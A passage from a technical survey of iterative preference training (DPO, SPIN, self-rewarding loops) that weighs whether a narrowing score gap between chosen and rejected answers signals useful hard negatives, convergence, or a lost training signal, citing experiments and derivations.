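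Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 23.75% before training. Pairing the answer two standard deviations above the mean with the one two below raised it to 48.18%, and the usual method of pairing the best of five samples with the worst raised it to 45.23%. The closest pair, at two and one standard deviations above the mean, helped least, raising it to 34.63%.

In a more informative follow-up, Xiao and colleagues drew 400 samples per prompt. In one series of runs, they always used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen sample and varied only the rejected one. The gaps below are estimates that assume scores are normally distributed, which puts the best of 400 answers about three standard deviations above the mean.

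| Position of the rejected answer | Approximate gap, in standard deviations | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 6 | 42.0% |
| Two below the mean | 5 | 49.1% |
| One below the mean | 4 | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 3 | 48.2% |
| One above the mean | 2 | 42.3% |
| Two above the mean | 1 | 28.4% |

Narrowing the gap from six standard deviations to three raised the win rate by six points, but narrowing it further to one lowered it by twenty. A smaller gap therefore means better negatives among the widest gaps, but not among the narrowest. Across a broad range in between, the position of the rejected answer hardly matters.

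The poor result for the widest gap also explains why more sampling can hurt. With best-versus-worst pairs, the win rate was 45.2% for 5 samples, 46.9% for 20, 43.0% for 60 and 42.0% for 400, although the chosen answers kept getting better. Xiao and colleagues suggest that such a large score gap saturates the DPO loss. The judge's scores don't enter that loss, so the gap would have to affect it indirectly. Perhaps the worst of 400 answers is usually an oddity, such as a garbled or truncated text, that the policy soon learns to avoid without learning much else. Consistent with this, the best-versus-worst pairs reached the lowest training loss of the six sets of pairs compared. Xiao and colleagues instead took the worst of only five answers as the rejected one and the best of all the samples as the chosen one. More samples then generally improved the model.

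The training loss barely moved on the closest pairs, so the policy was not learning to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. Two pairs in the 400-sample runs suggest why. The first pairs the highest-scoring answer with the answer two standard deviations above the mean, and the second pairs the answers two and one standard deviations above the mean. The gap is about one standard deviation in both, but training on the first pair gave 28.4% and training on the second gave 35.2%, even though its chosen answer scored lower. ArmoRM's ranking may be least reliable at the very top, where an answer's score is more likely to be partly due to luck.

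These positions don't translate directly into rounds of a loop, because Xiao and colleagues moved the rejected answer within a fixed spread. In a loop that pairs the best of seven samples with the worst, the positions stay about 1.35 standard deviations above and below the mean while the spread contracts. But if the judge's error stays the same size, a contracting spread brings the answers closer together relative to that error, just as choosing nearer positions does.

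In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested close pairs that the model hadn't written. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from many models, rated by a language model. They divided the pairs into three groups by rating gap, sampled 5,000 from each group and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. Results improved as the gap widened. On the closest pairs, training was slow and the implicit margins stayed small.

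They then tried MixDPO, which first applies DPO to the wide-gap pairs, from widest to narrowest. It then runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen answers from the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5. With GPT-4.1 as the evaluator, the length-controlled win rate rose from 9.4% under plain DPO to 14.4%, and adding the supervised stage also beat dropping the close pairs. However, the Arena-Hard score fell from 20.4% to 16.6%.

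This supports the claim by Pang, Zhu and colleagues that close pairs still carry useful information, but that information is in the chosen answer, since supervised fine-tuning never uses the rejected one. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that close answers make good negatives, and the DPO runs on the same kind of pair suggest they don't.

Fairly close pairs may not all belong in the supervised stage, however. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered the win rate to 6.5%. At 1.5, with about half the data in the supervised stage, it fell to 3.8%, almost the same as the starting model's. Pairs with gaps between 0.5 and 1.5 may well have been useful to DPO, or the supervised stage, which comes last, may have undone the preference training once it became long enough.

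Image generators follow the same pattern. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated four images per prompt and scored them with a reward model. Training on only the pair with the widest gap was faster and reached a higher final score than training on all six pairs, and training on the pair with the narrowest gap did worst. The comparison is confounded, though, because the widest pair always contains the best of the four images and the narrowest often doesn't.

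### How much the chosen answer matters

Most comparisons between wide and narrow gaps have this problem. On a scale from 1 to 5, a gap of 3 requires a chosen answer rated at least 4, but a gap of 0.5 is possible almost anywhere on the scale. Sorting pairs by gap therefore also roughly sorts them by the quality of the chosen answer.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested the effects of chosen and rejected answer quality separately. They started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they collected five answers of different quality, as graded by Skywork, a large reward model. In one set of runs, they kept the best answer as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. In another, they kept the worst answer as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. The base model's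 length-controlled win rate was 12.7%.

| What narrows the gap | Widest gap | | | Narrowest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better rejected answer | 36.5% | 34.5% | 34.2% | 33.6% |
| A worse chosen answer | 36.5% | 30.9% | 26.7% | 25.8% |

Narrowing the gap by using better rejected answers reduced performance by three points, while using worse chosen answers reduced it by nearly eleven. A second experiment kept the chosen answers fixed and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 points on Skywork's scale added 1.4 points to the win rate. With a different set of chosen answers, widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8. Better chosen answers at a nearly constant gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

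The gap itself has little effect over this range. Moderately close rejected answers do slight harm here, which doesn't support the view that a smaller gap means better negatives. But the harm is small, so a gap that shrinks because the rejected answers have improved is little cause for concern.

Pan and colleagues also have a theoretical result about loops like SPIN, in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the policy writes the rejected ones. When the implicit margin is near zero, every weight is about one half, and the average DPO gradient is

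$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y_l \sim \pi}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big).$$

The second expectation is zero. For each answer, $\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ equals $\nabla_\theta \pi$, and the probabilities of all answers sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero. The remaining term is $\beta/2$ times the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. The next term in the expansion adds a penalty for drifting from the reference model. On average, the rejected answers therefore contribute almost nothing to these updates, whether or not they are close to the chosen ones.

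In practice, the two methods performed nearly equally well. DPO with fixed chosen answers and freshly sampled rejected ones reached a 37.6% win rate on UltraFeedback, against 35.8% for more supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen answers. On a second dataset, Open Assistant 2, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%.

This could also explain why SPIN stalled in the DNPO experiments. SPIN reuses the dataset from the supervised fine-tuning that came before it. If SPIN amounts to more of the same training, the model had little left to learn from it, whatever the size of the gap.

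The derivation no longer holds when a judge selects the rejected answer. The worst of seven samples isn't a typical draw from the policy, so its expected gradient isn't zero, and rejected answers can matter more in self-rewarding loops. An experiment by Pan and colleagues gives some support for this. When they mixed rejected answers from the model itself into the UltraFeedback pairs, at 10% of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, with the average quality of the chosen answers unchanged. With poor chosen answers, it rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. This suggests that training against a model's own mistakes helps more when the chosen answers are good.

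### When both answers are nearly the same

When one model writes both answers, they can be too close. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, compared pairs sampled from Mistral-7B-Instruct with UltraFeedback's pairs, whose answers come from other models. The average sentence-embedding similarity between the chosen and rejected answers was 0.86 for Mistral's pairs and 0.64 for UltraFeedback's. Mistral's answers had average log-probabilities of −107.8 and −110.4, a gap of 2.6 nats, compared with about 100 nats for UltraFeedback's.

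*AIPO* raises two objections to such pairs. The reward model has trouble ranking them, and forcing the policy to separate two similar, highly probable texts may produce gradients that are too large. The paper offers the hypothesis that both effects push the model towards long, uninformative answers. (Wang and colleagues, who found that the two answers' representations converge, argue the opposite about the gradient, that it becomes too small.)

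When PairRM ranked the model's own answers instead of UltraFeedback's, the trained model's answers grew from an average of 1,623 characters to 2,198, and the lengthening got worse over repeated rounds. But the length-controlled win rate also rose, from 20.8% to 23.7%, so the near-identical pairs did some good. They may have lengthened the answers through the judge's choices. If two answers are equally correct and clear, a reward model with a slight preference for length will choose the longer one, and over thousands of such pairs, length is the most consistent difference that training can pick up.

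The proposed cure fits this account better than it fits the one about gradients. Write $s_\theta$ for the policy's log-probability gap and $s_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's. DPO's weight is $\sigma(\beta(s_{\text{ref}} - s_\theta))$, and the modified loss changes it to

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[(1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{ref}} - s_\theta]\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small positive number. At the start of a round the two gaps are equal, so the weight is $\sigma(\alpha\beta s_{\text{ref}})$. It is above one half if the reference model already gives the chosen answer the higher probability, and below one half if the reference model and the judge disagree. The model's own samples lose about 0.27 nats per token, so a chosen answer that runs 100 tokens longer than the rejected one typically starts some 27 nats behind and gets less weight. The loss works partly as a length penalty, and the paper's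 appendix notes the resemblance.

The method reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct when it included a term that raises the probability of the chosen answer, as in iterative reasoning preference optimization. SPPO, a competing iterative method, reached 38.8% with slightly longer answers, and the two were level on Arena-Hard. So near-identical pairs are usable, provided that something prevents length from determining which answer is chosen.

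### Why the experiments disagree

The studies narrowed different gaps, and some of them changed the chosen answer in the process.

| Study | Whose gap | Chosen answer as the gap narrows | Effect of close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Cui and colleagues | The policy's | May change | Better than random pairs |
| Sun and colleagues | The policy's | Stays the same | Better with less weight |
| Xiao and colleagues, 400 samples | The reward model's | Stays the same | Harmless at first, then costly |
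| Pang, Zhu and colleagues | The annotator's ratings | May change | Worse under DPO |
| Pan and colleagues, best answer chosen | The reward model's | Stays the same | Slightly worse |

A small implicit margin, which is the policy's own measure of the gap, means the model hasn't yet learned to distinguish the chosen sample from the rejected one. If the judge's scores are close, however, there may not be much of a distinction to learn. The two measures are only weakly correlated, and the strongest evidence for close pairs comes from selecting on the policy's margin alone, so that evidence doesn't tell us whether a shrinking judged gap means better negatives.

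Label quality accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. The annotation study treats PairRM's labels as correct by definition, so a pair on which the policy is undecided is a chance for it to learn. Sun and colleagues assume that some labels are wrong, so a pair on which the policy and the judge disagree may be mislabeled, and DPO gives exactly those pairs the largest weights.

At the start of a round, every weight is one half, so swapping the labels on a pair exactly reverses its update. If a label is right with probability $p$, the pair's average contribution is therefore $2p - 1$ times what it would be if the label were always right. At 90% accuracy, that is 80% of the full update. At 69%, the earlier figure for random pairs with a spread of 0.2, it is 38%, and at 55% it is only 10%. The random part of the update doesn't shrink as the average does, so close pairs with poor labels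 contribute mostly noise.

### When a close pair is a useful hard negative

A close pair helps only if the judge can still tell which answer is worse, which depends on how large the gap is relative to the judge's error on that kind of answer. This favors tasks with a reliable checker. A proof with one false step may read almost exactly like a correct one, but a checker that finds the false step will always label that proof as the worse answer. If a judge that is typically off by 0.3 scores two chat replies 4.1 and 4.0, the reply with the lower score may be the better one.

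The chosen answer also must not get worse. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, narrowing the gap did little harm when the rejected answer improved, but it removed nearly half of the gain from training when the chosen answer got worse. The chosen answers therefore need their own score on a fixed scale.

The policy must have something left to learn from the pair. An implicit margin near zero is a good sign if the reference model has stayed the same since before preference training, but it means nothing right after the reference is reset. The pair should also teach the policy to avoid the mistake itself. If the chosen answer is only longer, or makes the same point in a style the judge prefers, the policy will learn length or style instead.

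Finally, the chosen and rejected responses can't be so similar that training on them causes likelihood displacement. If they are, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response is safer than preference training on the pair.

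## The case that a smaller gap means convergence

A gap can also shrink because training is nearly finished. Once the model's answers are as good as the answers it learns from, a judge scores the two about equally and further rounds change little. A proof supports this reading for self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which pairs each dataset answer with one of the model's own. Chen and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, SPIN stops changing the policy exactly when the policy has the same distribution as the dataset.

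### Why SPIN stops at the data

Let $p_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution of the dataset's answers to a prompt and $p_t$ the policy at the start of a round. SPIN draws $y$ from $p_{\text{data}}$ and $y'$ from $p_t$, then looks for a new policy $p$ that minimizes

$$L(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(m)\big], \qquad m = \lambda\left[\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y' \mid x)}{p_t(y' \mid x)}\right].$$

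Here $m$ is the implicit margin, with $\lambda$ in place of DPO's $\beta$. The function $\ell$ can be any convex, decreasing function with a negative slope at zero, such as DPO's $-\log\sigma(m)$. If the policy does not change, every margin is zero and the loss is $\ell(0)$, which for DPO's function is $\log 2$, or about 0.693.

Suppose the policy already matches the data. Then $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from the same distribution, so the pair is just as likely with the two answers swapped. Swapping them flips the sign of the margin, so under any new policy, positive and negative margins cancel and the average margin is zero. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(m)$ is at least $\ell$ of the average margin (Jensen's inequality), so the loss can't fall below $\ell(0)$. The current policy already achieves this bound, so it is optimal.

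If the policy doesn't match the data, a better one exists. The argument uses the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is the average log-ratio of two distributions when $p$ generates the answers. Replace the current policy with the data distribution itself. For small $\lambda$, the loss changes by approximately

$$\lambda\,\ell'(0)\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_t) + \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})\big].$$

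Since $\ell'(0)$ is negative, the loss falls by an amount that is, to first order, proportional to the sum of the two divergences. That sum is zero only when the distributions are equal.

### A prompt with two possible answers

For DPO's loss function, Chen and colleagues also derive the policy that minimizes the loss in a given round:

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

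Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the dataset contains the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. The policy starts at 50% for each, and $\lambda$ is 2. After one round, the new probabilities are proportional to $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.632$ and $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.316$, which gives 0.67 and 0.33 after normalizing. A second round gives 0.74 and 0.26. For the judged gap in this table, the judge scores the first answer 1 and the second 0.

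| Round | Policy at the start | Average judged gap | Sum of KL divergences | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.597 |
| 2 | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.670 |
| 3 | (0.74, 0.26) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.688 |

If a round reaches its minimum loss, the average implicit margin in the training log at the end of the round equals the KL sum at its start, whatever the value of $\lambda$. So if the final margin fell from 0.42 to 0.09 to 0.02 over successive rounds, it would measure how far the policy was from the data at the start of each round. The lowest possible loss rises toward $\log 2$ because the pairs become harder to separate.

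Real runs can't be following this formula closely. Chen and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ for most of their training, which makes the exponent 10. In the example, reaching the exact minimum in the first round would put the odds at about a million to one in favor of the first answer, and the second round would overshoot even further in the other direction. The formula converges only if $\lambda$ is above one half. Real runs presumably stay stable because they use tiny learning rates and stop long before the minimum. The theorem therefore identifies the point at which SPIN would stop changing, but doesn't show that a run with practical settings reaches it.

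Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, also prove a bound on how fast SPIN converges. They treat SPIN as a game in which a reward function is optimized to distinguish the dataset's answers from the policy's, while the policy is optimized to make them indistinguishable. The distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

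This guarantee also covers only the average of the policies from all rounds, whereas developers use the last one. Its proof replaces the logistic loss with a linear one and requires the reward to be bounded. SPIN doesn't bound the reward, which is one reason Li and colleagues propose a modified method that does.

### Pairs at the point of convergence

The two answers in a pair can still differ after convergence. When the policy in the example reaches (0.8, 0.2), the chosen and rejected answers differ in 32% of pairs, and one may be much better than the other. But the better answer is rejected as often as it is chosen, so the labels carry no information, and the average gap is zero because positive and negative gaps cancel.

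Training on a finite sample of such pairs fits noise. Out of 100 pairs, about 32 will contain two different answers, and the first answer could easily be chosen in 19 of them and the second in 13 by chance. The loss is then lowest at a margin of $\log(19/13) \approx 0.38$ in favor of the first answer. Fitting that margin would raise the first answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.83 with $\lambda = 2$, and to 0.99 with $\lambda = 0.1$.

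Language models are more prone to this problem than the example suggests. A dataset usually has only one pair of answers per prompt, so a model with enough capacity can lower its loss by memorizing which answer was chosen, without conflicting with any other pair for that prompt.

### SPIN's own results

Chen and colleagues ran four rounds of SPIN on a seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, the dataset that also supplied SPIN's chosen answers. Their main measure was the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

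| Round | Average afterwards | Gain | Peak learning rate | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.14 | | | |
| 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 | 5e-7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 | 5e-7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 | 1e-7 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 | 1e-7 | 5.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the shrinking gains that the model had reached a limiting point. The drop from the first gain to the second supports this, since both rounds used the same learning rate and $\lambda$, and the second had twice as many pairs. The last two gains are much weaker evidence. Because they believed the model was close to convergence, Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth before the third round and raised $\lambda$ fiftyfold before the fourth. Either change would make the policy move less, even if the model could still improve.

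Benchmark scores are also an indirect measure of convergence, because the theorem is about matching the dataset's distribution, not accuracy. Nearly four fifths of the total gain came from two of the six benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a point. In one example, the model's answer after three rounds resembled the dataset's only in its opening. The prompt was a question about how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbors. In the dataset's answer, the assistant says it has no access to the latest data and suggests where to look. The model's answer opens with a similar disclaimer but then gives growth forecasts attributed to a 2019 PwC report.

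Several other results show that a plateau can be specific to the data or training method. More passes over the first round's pairs brought little improvement after the second pass and never reached the level of the second round, but the model improved again when it was trained with new rejected answers. Another epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the dataset lowered the average from 58.14 to 57.23, so that method seemed to have exhausted the dataset, yet SPIN gained five points from a subset of it. This also suggests that SPIN isn't always equivalent to more supervised fine-tuning, although Pan and colleagues derive that equivalence for margins near zero. After the fourth round, ordinary DPO on 62,000 new preference pairs added another 0.89 points, so the model could still improve, even if SPIN could no longer improve it.

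Li and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. They ran three rounds of SPIN on Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller model, again with UltraChat answers as the target. The average over four benchmarks rose from 63.2 for the base model to 64.0, 64.4 and 64.8 after successive rounds. Their modified method reached 66.7 with the same dataset and number of rounds. SPIN's small gains therefore don't show that the model had learned all it could from the dataset.

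They also found that the size of SPIN's gradient fell during training from about $10^4$ to about $10^{-4}$. This drop is more likely evidence against convergence than for it. At the theorem's resting point, every pair has a weight of one half, and the updates from individual pairs cancel only on average, so a small batch would still produce a noticeable gradient. The gradient probably can't come this close to zero unless the weights do too, which happens when the policy has separated almost every pair by a wide margin. This separation is easy when the model's answers are still recognizably different from the dataset's, or when the model has memorized the labels.

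### Spreadsheet formulas

If a task has checkable answers, researchers can measure how far the policy is from its target when the gains stop. *Formula SPIN* (Xie, 2026) adapts SPIN to writing spreadsheet formulas from plain-English questions. It starts with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on about 70,000 questions with reference formulas. In each round, the model writes a formula for each training question, and a program runs it and compares the result with the reference formula's. Formulas that give a wrong result become rejected answers with full weight. Formulas that give the right result but are written differently from the reference get at most a quarter of that weight. Exact copies of the reference and formulas that fail to run get no weight.

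| Round | Formula matches the reference exactly | Formula gives the right result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 68.2% | 81.1% |
| 1 | 70.1% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 74.1% | 86.9% |
| 4 | 74.9% | 87.1% |

Scores then leveled off. On a second test set, drawn from real spreadsheets, exact matches rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over the first four rounds and then stayed between 68.9% and 69.2%. Xie interprets this as the convergence that SPIN's theory predicts and recommends stopping after three or four rounds. (Plain SPIN peaked earlier on this task and then declined.)

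Xie also followed SPIN's schedule, cutting the learning rate to a fifth of its value and raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5.0 for the fourth round. Correct results rose by 1.4, 2.2 and 2.2 points over the three rounds with constant settings, then by only 0.2 in the round with the new settings. The flattening may be real, but the change of settings explains its timing equally well.

The formulas that the model wrote for its own training data are even stronger evidence against convergence. In the fourth round, 88.3% of them gave the right result, 1.8% had syntax errors, and the remaining 10% or so ran but gave a wrong result. That last share was about 11.5% in the first round. A policy that matched the reference formulas would make no such errors, because those formulas define the right result. The model had therefore stopped improving well short of its target, and it still produced almost as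 many useful rejected answers as at the start.

The model also had room to improve because it could often produce the right formula but didn't rank it first, a problem preference training is meant to correct. On a sample of 128 test questions, its most likely formula was right 86.7% of the time. Sampling ten formulas and choosing the result that most of them agreed on raised this to 93.8%.

### Gains that shrink while the gap stays the same

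Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization (Pang et al., 2024) shows the same flattening, with an answer checker that fixes the judged gap at 1. Over four rounds, the accuracy of Llama 2 70B Chat on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%, gains of 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points.

They take this as a sign of an upper limit on what the loop can learn, especially because it used the same prompts in every round. This is plausible because once a model solves most of its training problems, the remaining wrong solutions come increasingly from a few hard problems and from unlucky samples. The higher sampling temperature in the last two rounds may have added more unlucky samples, since it produces mistakes that the model wouldn't make at its usual setting.

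The supply of pairs didn't run out, since each round had 55,000 to 60,000. The model hadn't reached the limit of its ability either, since taking the majority answer from 32 samples raised its final accuracy from 81.6% to 88.7%. Diminishing gains and a shrinking gap often occur together, but either can happen without the other. An engineer who sees both shouldn't count them as two signs of convergence unless something links them, as the fixed target does in SPIN.

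### What the guarantee for self-rewarding training covers

A self-rewarding loop has no dataset of target answers, so SPIN's theorem doesn't apply to it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate guarantee for a simplified loop in which the reward for an answer is the policy's own log-probability for it, $r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. The loop of Yuan and colleagues instead uses the model's own grades as the reward.

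With this reward, an exact update in the usual DPO form gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

Suppose a question has two possible answers, the policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and $\beta$ is 1. Each round squares the odds of the first answer, so its probability rises to 0.69, 0.84 and then 0.96 over three rounds. If that answer is correct, the model has become more reliable. If it is wrong, the probability of a correct answer has fallen from 0.4 to 0.04. The update is the same in both cases because the formula doesn't include correctness.

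Fu and colleagues' theorem bounds how often the policy still lacks confidence after $T$ rounds. Write $y_T^*$ for the final policy's most likely answer to a prompt. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which that answer has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right).$$

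Here $n$ is the number of pairs per round, and $\kappa_0$ is the average of one over the probability of the initial policy's most likely answer, so it is larger when that policy is less sure. The second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so an unsure initial policy has little lasting effect. Fu and colleagues connect this to published experiments in which early rounds bring large gains and later rounds bring small ones.

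The guarantee assumes that the model class contains the best policy for the training objective. It also assumes that, on every prompt in every round, the most likely answer has a probability of at least $c$ and a log-probability at least $\gamma$ higher than that of the second most likely answer. The conditions on $c$ and $\gamma$ apply to the later policies as well as the initial one, so they assume some of the stability that one might want the theorem to prove.

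They are also demanding for long answers. If the most likely answer has 200 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. With a $c$ that small, the first term alone requires more than a billion pairs per round for the bound to be nontrivial, unless $\gamma$ is large. The theorem is more informative about short answers, such as a single number or a multiple-choice letter.

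The model converges toward confidence in $y_T^*$, the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, and the bound doesn't measure whether that answer is correct. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't fit an outside preference. They describe these rounds as building internal consistency, which they expect to prepare the model to learn efficiently later. But the later rounds use the same reward, so they don't add information from outside the model either.

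In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested how such rewards affect accuracy. They used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, with rewards based on the model's confidence or on agreement among its samples. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding a high average log-probability per token. This is close to Fu and colleagues' reward, apart from the division by length. Training changed the model's most likely answer from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong.

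On a larger set of about 17,000 problems, they rewarded solutions that agreed with the majority answer. Accuracy on held-out competition problems at first improved about as fast as it did with training on the true answers, but then fell while the reward kept rising. Their most stable settings only delayed the decline until about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the raw probability of the whole answer also failed, because it made the answers too short. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis by assuming all answers have the same length.

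Confidence training can help because a model's preferred answer is right more often than its other answers on many kinds of problem. He et al. found that training on problems where most of the top-scoring samples were wrong could still correct the model's answers to two unrelated problems. But how good the final model is depends on how well its confidence tracked correctness at the start.

The gap would vanish at this endpoint either way, because once the policy gives nearly all its probability to one answer, two samples are usually identical and so have the same score.

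### Where the convergence reading holds

SPIN's fixed target is the best support for reading a smaller gap as convergence, but it also limits how much the model can improve. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, describes SPIN's goal as recovering a policy at the level of the demonstrations. On prompts where the model was already better than the demonstrations, it gets worse as it converges.

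The theorem also requires a model that can represent the data. Suppose two prompts have target distributions of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), but the model has to give both prompts the same output distribution. Its best policy under SPIN's loss is (0.5, 0.5) on both. Training has then converged in the sense that no update lowers the loss, but the KL sum stays at 0.42 on each prompt. Training can therefore level off with a wide gap when the model is too small for its dataset. The log-probability plots in the DNPO study, in which SPIN's answers stayed far from the dataset's while its scores stopped rising, are consistent with this, although poor optimization could produce the same plots.

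When the policy writes both answers, they come from the same distribution before the judge labels them, however good or bad the model is. The central condition in SPIN's proof therefore holds from the first round. Only the judge creates a difference between chosen and rejected. Training stops changing the policy whenever the judge finds no difference between the answers, which can happen because they are all excellent, because they all share the same flaw, or because the policy writes the same answer every time.

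A fixed outside judge gives training a target again. If every round optimally balances the judge's score $r$ against drift from the previous policy, then after $T$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(T\,r(x,y)/\beta)$, which concentrates on the answers that the judge scores highest as $T$ grows. A shrinking gap can then mean that the policy is approaching these answers, which are only as good as the judge. If the judge changes along with the policy, as in a self-rewarding loop, the target changes too, and a gap near zero doesn't identify any particular endpoint.

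## The case that a smaller gap means a lost training signal

The gap can also shrink while the model still has a lot to learn. The two answers may have become so alike that training on them changes little, or the judge may no longer pick the better one. More rounds on such pairs waste computation or make the model worse, while different pairs or a better judge would let it improve.

### Replacing the rejected answers with old ones

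Wang and colleagues make this case in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the study in which the gap shrank ninefold. They argue that in ordinary self-rewarding, the chosen and rejected answers improve together, which reduces the contrast between them and weakens the DPO gradient. In their loop, the policy wrote and graded seven answers to each prompt. They used GPT-4o-mini only to measure the gap afterwards.

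Their remedy takes the rejected answers from a past version of the model and the chosen answers from an early version of the next one.

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model grades all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The answer with the lowest grade of the fourteen becomes the rejected one.
3. A DPO run on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
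4. The future model writes seven more answers. If the current model grades the best of them above the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place.
5. A second DPO run starts again from the current model and trains on the upgraded pairs. The result goes into the next round, and the loop discards the temporary model.

Each round therefore needs two DPO runs. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the old rejected answers but skips the future model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by the number of DPO runs, starting from 5.96% for the initial model.

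| DPO runs | Ordinary self-rewarding | Old rejected answers only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.99% | 11.61% | |
| 2 | 15.71% | 19.69% | 19.07% |
| 3 | 17.08% | 27.20% | |
| 4 | 19.69% | 29.06% | 29.44% |

The old rejected answers account for nearly all of the improvement. After the same number of runs, the future model adds almost nothing to the win rate, although the full method needs only half as many prompts. In the first run, the initial model is also the current model, so the first two methods differ only in how many answers they choose from, and their results are close. Their results differ more once the current model has changed from the initial one.

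Ordinary self-rewarding kept improving while its gap shrank, so the shrinking gap didn't mean that training had stopped working. Its gains over the four runs were 5.0, 4.7, 1.4 and 2.6 points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points at these win rates, so the fourth gain was probably larger than the third by chance. The model could also have improved by almost ten more points on the same prompts, so an engineer who took the small gap as a sign of convergence would have been wrong.

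Some of those points come from longer answers. The full method's answers averaged 2,063 characters, against 1,882 for ordinary self-rewarding. With AlpacaEval's correction for length, the full method's win rate was still eight points higher, at 27.9% against 19.9%.

It is less clear that the remedy works by restoring the gradient. Wang and colleagues also ran ordinary self-rewarding with an outside judge, the 13-billion-parameter AutoJ, and the win rate reached 28.94%. That was nearly as high as with the old rejected answers, even though the current model still wrote both answers in every pair. The length-controlled win rate was only 19.6%, so much of that gain came from longer answers too, but the Arena-Hard score rose from 8.8 to 13.8. Some of the problem therefore came from the labels. Combining AutoJ with the full method raised the uncorrected win rate further, to 35.4%, so the choice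 of pairs also mattered.

The benefit also varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate nearly doubled, from 18.1% under ordinary self-rewarding to 35.9%, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose only from 32.9% to 33.7%. Perhaps a larger model grades well enough to keep learning from its own close pairs, but the published gap measurements cover only the 8B model.

### Whether the gradient really vanishes

The theorem behind the remedy is a bound on the direction term of the DPO gradient:

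$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big\| \;\le\; C\,\|h_w - h_l\|.$$

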